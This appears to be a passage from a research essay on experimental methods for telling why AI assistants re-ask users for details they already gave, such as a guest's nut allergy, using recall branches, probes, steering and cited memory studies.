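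All of these tests need a rule for which questions count as re-asking. For phone calls, Bogavelli and colleagues told their judge model that an agent may read a detail back once to verify it, and had it score forgetting what the caller said separately from an agent repeating its own statements. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which includes requests for charts, distinguishes a model that has understood the user but still asks for confirmation from one that reopens something the user has already specified. If a user has mentioned a nut allergy, "No nuts, is that right?" only confirms it, whereas "Does anyone have allergies?" reopens it and is the kind of question worth testing.

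### What the model received

The log has to record the final input to the model, after the software has trimmed, summarised and added to it. Many products store facts about the user and run a search that puts a few of them into the context. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) examined failures of this kind of software in long conversations with fictional characters. In 36 of the audited cases the fact never reached the model, and in 64 it did but the reply did not use it.

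The main risk is logging what the developer's program sent rather than what the model received. Running an open-weights model on the experimenter's own computer avoids this problem. Some cases are also partial, such as a summary that says "discussed dietary needs" without mentioning nuts, and counting the allergy as present there would be a mistake.

### Branch and recall

When the assistant asks about allergies again at turn nine, the experimenter can copy the conversation up to just before that reply and ask the same model, "What did I tell you about allergies?" The new question is the only difference in the text the model receives.

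Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 400 dinner conversations and asks again about the allergy in 60 of them. The experimenter copies those 60 conversations and asks the assistant directly about the allergy in each copy. In one possible result it answers 57 correctly, and in another it answers 24 correctly. For comparison, the experimenter does the same with the other 340 conversations, and the assistant answers 323 correctly. The table shows how often the assistant re-asked when its recall was right and when it was wrong.

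| Invented result | Re-asked when recall was right | Re-asked when recall was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall right in 57 of the 60 | 57 of 380 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Recall right in 24 of the 60 | 24 of 347 (7%) | 36 of 53 (68%) |

With 57 correct, the assistant is as likely to ask about the allergy again when it can recall it as when it can't, so poor recall doesn't explain the repeated questions. With 24 correct, the repeated questions are concentrated in the conversations where recall fails.

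Some of the right answers could be guesses, since nuts are a common allergy. The experimenter can estimate how many by deleting the sentence about nuts from another set of copies and asking the same question. If r is the share of right answers in the intact copies and g the share in the copies without the sentence, then

corrected recall = (r − g) / (1 − g)

If the model outputs "nuts" in 10% of the copies without the sentence, 24 out of 60 becomes (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 33%, and 57 out of 60 becomes about 94%.

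The direct question can also change the context. If a product searches a store of facts, the word "allergies" may retrieve a fact that "final menu" didn't. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most of the memory systems tested answered direct requests for a fact almost perfectly. When a request depended on the fact only indirectly, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of runs. One system could state the user's tree-nut allergy when asked, but still recommended macarons, which contain almonds. The experimenter therefore has to log the context in the copy as well, or reuse the results of the first search.

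A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because an assistant playing a forgetful character might say "I don't recall" in the copy too. To check, the experimenter can have the model fill in a form headed "dietary requirements mentioned so far", which gives it less opportunity to act forgetful. The amount of written reasoning should also be the same for the direct question and the menu request, because extra reasoning before one of them could make the comparison unfair. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps models produce facts that they learned in training but can't immediately recall.

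### Available, accessible and consulted

An old experiment on people shows why correct recall in 57 of the 60 cases wouldn't necessarily mean that the assistant had the allergy in mind when it asked.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, played word lists to Canadian high-school students and analysed 929 of their records. Each word or group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half the students then received a recall sheet with the category names, and the other half received numbered blank lines. For the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16.

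Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, so they must have stored about the same amount. Tulving and Pearlstone called a memory available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Many words were available to the students with blank sheets but not accessible until they were given a cue. Guessing explained little of the difference. On one list, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average, and chance guesses would account for only 0.16 of a word.

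Tulving and Pearlstone insisted that conditions stay identical until the moment of recall. They had to compare different students, and they warned that a student's first recall test could affect the second. Copying a conversation meets their requirement better than testing students in a classroom, because an experimenter can run the same model from the same text as often as necessary without one run affecting the next.

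The question "What did I tell you about allergies?" gives the model a cue, like a category name on the recall sheet, while "Give me the final menu" is closer to a blank line. A right answer to the direct question shows that the allergy was available at turn nine, but not that the model retrieved it when writing the reply. The model may have failed to retrieve it because nothing in the request prompted it to, which would be a learned retrieval failure. Or it may have retrieved the allergy and asked anyway, which would be a character habit.

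In another set of copies, the user says, "Give me the menu now, without any questions," and doesn't mention allergies in that request. The experimenter compares the share of menus that contain nuts with the share in copies without the allergy sentence. If half the menus contain nuts in both sets, the sentence had no effect. If the share falls to 2% when the sentence is there, the model can use the allergy without a reminder. That wouldn't prove it did so in the original run, because forbidding questions may make it read the conversation more carefully.

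Feng, Ma and Chersoni ran a paired test much like this one in *Know It, Act on It* (2026). They hid 1,000 user preferences in long conversation histories, then asked about each one directly and also set a task in which it ought to matter. They ran the two tests in separate sessions so that one couldn't prompt the other. Four models given no history answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly, so guessing was rare. With the history in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of the preferences users had stated outright, but it acted on only about two-thirds of those it recalled. GPT-4o mini acted on about 16%. That figure rose to about 55% when software called Mem0 extracted facts from the history and gave GPT-4o mini the relevant ones. The weights were the same in both cases, so much of the original failure came from how hard the fact was to pick out of the text.

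Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, found a much larger gap in real conversations with "Luke", a diary companion that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They collected 72 moments when users referred to something from an earlier session. With all earlier turns in its context, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about those sessions but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its ordinary replies. A good reply doesn't need to mention every fact, so a fairer measure is the share of replies that showed any memory of the topic, which was 22.2%. Another 38.9% were generic sympathy, which may have been the companion's manner, since a supportive listener doesn't always go into details. But in 23.6% of the replies the model made something up, and a speaker who could recall the true fact would have little reason to do that.

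The gap is smaller when the request clearly needs the fact. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) paired direct questions with requests that depended on the same facts. Models with the full context recalled a fact but didn't use it in 11–16% of pairs, compared with 21–27% for memory systems. All three studies measured how often models ignore a fact, not how often they ask for it again.

### Distance, number and similarity

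The experimenter can also vary how hard the allergy is to retrieve. The sentence about the nut allergy might be 500 or 50,000 tokens back, the user might mention the diets of one guest or sixteen, and the other facts might be similar, such as a shellfish allergy, or unrelated, such as parking. The n-back studies and the tests with long lists varied distance and number, but they used letters and values rather than questions to a user.

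If retrieval is weak, the assistant should recall the allergy less reliably and ask about it again more often as the mention of the allergy moves further back in the conversation and more similar facts surround it. If the text is missing, the assistant would behave normally until the conversation became long enough for the software to trim or summarise it, and then start asking far more often.

An architectural limit is easiest to test in a model that uses only sliding-window attention. If the model has 30 layers and each lets a position attend to the last 1,000 tokens, information can reach the reply, layer by layer, from at most about 30,000 tokens back. If the nut sentence is further back than that and no later message mentions it, changing "nuts" to "eggs" can't alter any probability in the reply, apart from rounding errors. If the probabilities do change, the information reached the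 reply, and the architecture didn't stop the model from using it. In a model with full attention, the change will nearly always make some difference, which shows that the text can influence the reply but not that the influence is useful.

As a memory task gets harder, an assistant could ask more questions either because its recall weakens or because it has a habit of checking when there is more reason to. A caterer may not confirm one guest's diet but probably should confirm sixteen, and plans also change over a long conversation. At every level of difficulty, the experimenter should measure how often the assistant asks and, in a separate branch of the same conversation, how accurately it recalls the details when asked directly. If questions rise from 5% to 30% while direct recall stays at 98%, weak recall isn't a good explanation for the increase. The padding should also contain the same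 number of turns at each length, so that the assistant doesn't have more of its own earlier replies to imitate in longer conversations.

### The same weights before and after post-training

If the assistant character causes the re-asking, a base model given the same conversation should re-ask less. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared recall across four stages of OLMo-2 but gave the models no chance to ask anything. Gong tested base and post-trained models but used a list for the base models and a chat for the post-trained ones.

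A fairer test would give both models the same tokens, with the dinner conversation written as a plain transcript between a host and a caterer. The experimenter would measure how likely each model is to have the caterer ask about allergies next, and separately whether it can complete "The guest who can't eat nuts is". A plain transcript may not bring out the assistant character, though, so both models should also see the conversation in the chat format.

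The main confound is that post-training changes ability as well as character. One way to control for this is to adjust the difficulty until both models recall equally well, then compare how often they ask questions. For example, if the post-trained model recalls 90% at 20,000 tokens and the base model recalls 90% only at 8,000, the comparison should use those lengths, though a longer conversation may itself prompt more questions.

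Another experiment, which nobody seems to have tried, would use activation steering to push the base version of Gemma 2 27B towards the assistant without changing any weights. Lu and colleagues found that the direction separating the assistant from other characters also exists in base models, where it mainly promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. In that model, the main directions that distinguish characters were nearly the same before and after post-training. If the steered base model started to ask about allergies again while its recall stayed the same, post-training wouldn't be needed to explain the habit.

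### Changing the speaker

Prompts are the easiest way to change the character, but Wang and colleagues showed that telling a strong model to forget like a person often has no effect on its recall. To test re-asking, the experimenter needs different prompts, and might add one of three sentences of about the same length to the system message: "You never ask a client the same question twice", "You keep in mind what each guest cannot eat", or "You write to clients in a plain, formal style".

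The sentence about style is the control, because any extra sentence may change a model's behaviour a little. The sentence about food gives the model a retrieval cue. If it stops the re-asking, the assistant probably needed a reminder of the allergy rather than a different manner. The sentence about repeated questions changes the assistant's manner but also prompts the model to look back at the text, because it has to check whether the user has already answered. De Lima and Yang probably saw this effect when larger models began to discount repeated topics once the prompt made repetition matter.

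An example in the prompt can have the same problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes adding one model dialogue to the prompt while keeping everything else the same. In the dialogue, the assistant asks which city the user means, gets the reply "Salt Lake City" and answers. The added text also includes an instruction not to repeat questions. If the model re-asked less often after such a prompt, the cause could be the instruction or the example, which may have shown the model how to use what the user said.

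Steering adds no words, so it gives the model no verbal cue. But strong steering can impair a model, so the experimenter should start with weak steering, increase it gradually, and stop when performance on an unrelated task begins to drop. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer would show how much any disturbance affects performance.

The assistant direction may also be the wrong one to test. It separates the assistant from characters such as ghosts and pirates, but the habit is a difference between replies that ask again for information and replies that don't. An experimenter could get a more suitable vector by averaging activations over each kind of reply and subtracting one average from the other, using only conversations where direct recall was correct. If removing that vector reduced re-asking and left recall unchanged, that would be good evidence for a habit.

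### A price on questions

An assistant that double-checks a catering order out of caution should do so less often when a question would cause a long delay. The experimenter could tell the assistant that the user is about to board a plane and that any question will delay the order by an hour, then compare its replies with those for a delay of a minute. The test should use a minor detail, such as the colour of the napkins, rather than an allergy, where almost no delay outweighs the risk. If the assistant asks about napkins just as often however long the delay, either the habit is rigid or the model isn't weighing the delay at all.

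How the assistant acts when it doesn't ask matters more than how many questions disappear. If it chooses the blue napkins that the user requested at turn two, it was able to use that request all along. If it chooses colours at random, the questions were making up for poor retrieval.

There seems to be no published test that varies the penalty for re-asking, although several studies include parts of such a test. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a simulated user who corrects the agent only while a clarification budget lasts. The user's first question is ambiguous, so the agent is actually missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the researchers give agents a tool for asking the user questions and tell them in the prompt that the task "may be missing critical information". In other runs, the researchers supply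 the missing facts without waiting for a question.

That warning illustrates the main confound, because it makes a gap seem more likely, and an agent should then ask more even if the penalty for asking hasn't changed. A high penalty can have the opposite effect, because a user who imposes an hour's penalty for a question probably thinks the instructions are complete. The experimenter can check by deleting the napkin sentence from half the conversations. A sensible assistant should still ask more often when the colour is actually missing, whatever the penalty.

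### Training on style alone

Training on a few dozen examples might be enough to change how a model speaks, but is unlikely to make it much better at searching long texts. An experimenter could train one copy of the model on fifty short dialogues in which the user gives every necessary fact in the last message and a brisk assistant does the job without asking questions. Because the dialogues are short, they give no practice at retrieving information from far back. A second copy would train on the same dialogues, except that the assistant confirms each fact first.

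The tests afterwards should use new tasks, such as long conversations about travel or house repairs. If the habit explanation is right, the brisk model should ask fewer redundant questions than the other model and still get the details right. If the problem is retrieval, the brisk model should also ask fewer questions but make more mistakes. Mai and Carson-Berndsen's experiment was different because it retrained BlenderBot directly against redundant questions.

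Examples of style can also teach a task. Hu and Lewis found that worked examples in the prompt improved n-back performance, and short dialogues could likewise teach a model that the user's details matter. Testing direct recall before and after training would reveal this. The training might also suppress all questions, including useful ones, so some of the new tasks should leave out a fact that the assistant needs.

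### Looking for the allergy inside the model

With open weights, the experimenter can check whether the model's activations encode the allergy when the assistant asks about it again. The experiment uses many versions of the conversation, in which the guest can't eat nuts, can't eat eggs, can't eat fish, or has no restriction. The experimenter trains a linear probe to identify which of the four cases applies, using the activations just before the reply, and then tests it on new conversations, where chance accuracy is 25%.

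The probe's result may depend on where it reads. Once the assistant has written "Does anyone have allergies", the last word is a cue, and attention may retrieve the earlier mention of nuts at that point even if the model had not retrieved it before. If the probe fails before the reply but succeeds at "allergies", that would suggest the model selected the question before retrieving the fact. If the probe succeeds at both points, the fact was present before the reply began.

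But a probe may read information that the model doesn't use, as Gong found with lures. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. The experimenter can copy the activations that carry the allergy from the version with eggs into the version with nuts, then have the model write a menu. If the menu now avoids eggs and allows nuts, those activations affect what the model writes.

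The next step is to strengthen the pattern for "nuts" in runs where the assistant asks about the allergy again. If the question disappears, the pattern was probably too weak to influence the reply. If the question remains but goes away when the experimenter subtracts the direction for asking again, the habit is the better explanation. Blurring the pattern for the sister's shellfish, much as Gong blurred the competing letters, would test for interference. Each change needs a control with a random direction of the same size, though even with that control, a strong push can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. So if strengthening "nuts" stops the question, that doesn't quite show that a weak signal caused it.

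### Deciding a single case

Few people who run into this problem will want to run eight experiments. For one conversation, the log and three kinds of copy are usually enough. The experimenter leaves turn nine unchanged in the first kind, asks directly about allergies in the second, and demands the menu without questions in the third. The experimenter makes each kind with and without the nut sentence and runs each version 20 times, for a total of 120 short runs.

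The repeats matter because replies vary from run to run. If the assistant re-asks in only one of the 20 unchanged copies, the user happened to get an unlikely reply. People's recall also varies between attempts. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment in which people recalled a list three times in a row, and only about half the words came up every time.

| Allergy in the log | Direct question | Menu without questions | Most likely explanation |
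|---|---|---|---|
| No | | | Missing text |
| Yes | Mostly wrong | Nuts as often as without the sentence | Learned retrieval failure |
| Yes | Mostly right | Nuts as often as without the sentence | Learned retrieval failure that a cue repairs |
| Yes | Mostly right | Nuts rarely | Character habit or task misunderstanding |

The experimenter can separate the two possibilities in the last row by asking, in further copies of the conversation, which dinner the menu is for. An assistant that describes a different party misunderstood the request. These runs can't distinguish an architectural limit from a retrieval failure, but a limit isn't a plausible explanation when a model with full attention has only nine short turns to process. Results will often be less clear-cut than the table. If the menus contain nuts 20% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the model uses the allergy in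 only some runs.

### When two explanations are true together

The invented result with 24 right answers out of 60 is already a mixed case. The assistant re-asked in 68% of the conversations where recall failed, but also in 7% of those where it succeeded. Let r be the chance that the model recalls the allergy, b the chance that it asks when it does, and a the chance that it asks when it doesn't. Then

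P(re-ask) = r × b + (1 − r) × a

With r = 347/400, the first term is 6% and the second is 9%, which together give the 15% of conversations with a re-ask. If better training raised recall to 100% without changing how the assistant asks, about 28 of the 60 questions would remain. If changing how it asks removed every question, the assistant would still be unable to recall the allergy in 53 conversations, and in 36 of those it would no longer ask the question that protected the guest. This calculation assumes that the direct question measures what the model could recall at turn nine. Since the direct question is also a cue, retrieval at that turn was probably worse than the calculation implies.

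Weak retrieval could trigger the question, since even a faint trace of the allergy might be enough to make a careful assistant ask. Koriat (1993) argued that people can't directly check whether something is in their memory, so they judge by whatever comes to mind when they try to retrieve it. Someone may feel sure of knowing a name, for example, because they remember its first letter. If something similar happens in the assistant, either strengthening the trace or removing the direction for asking again should stop the question, but only strengthening the trace should keep almonds off the menu.

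Missing text can combine with a habit in much the same way. If a summary includes "discussed dietary needs" but not the details, the assistant can infer that there were some, and a careful speaker will ask what they were. A misunderstanding can also combine with a habit. If the assistant isn't sure whether Saturday's dinner is the one the user has been planning, it would be useful to ask that. An assistant with a habit of asking about allergies may ask about those instead, and the user will think it has forgotten the nut allergy.
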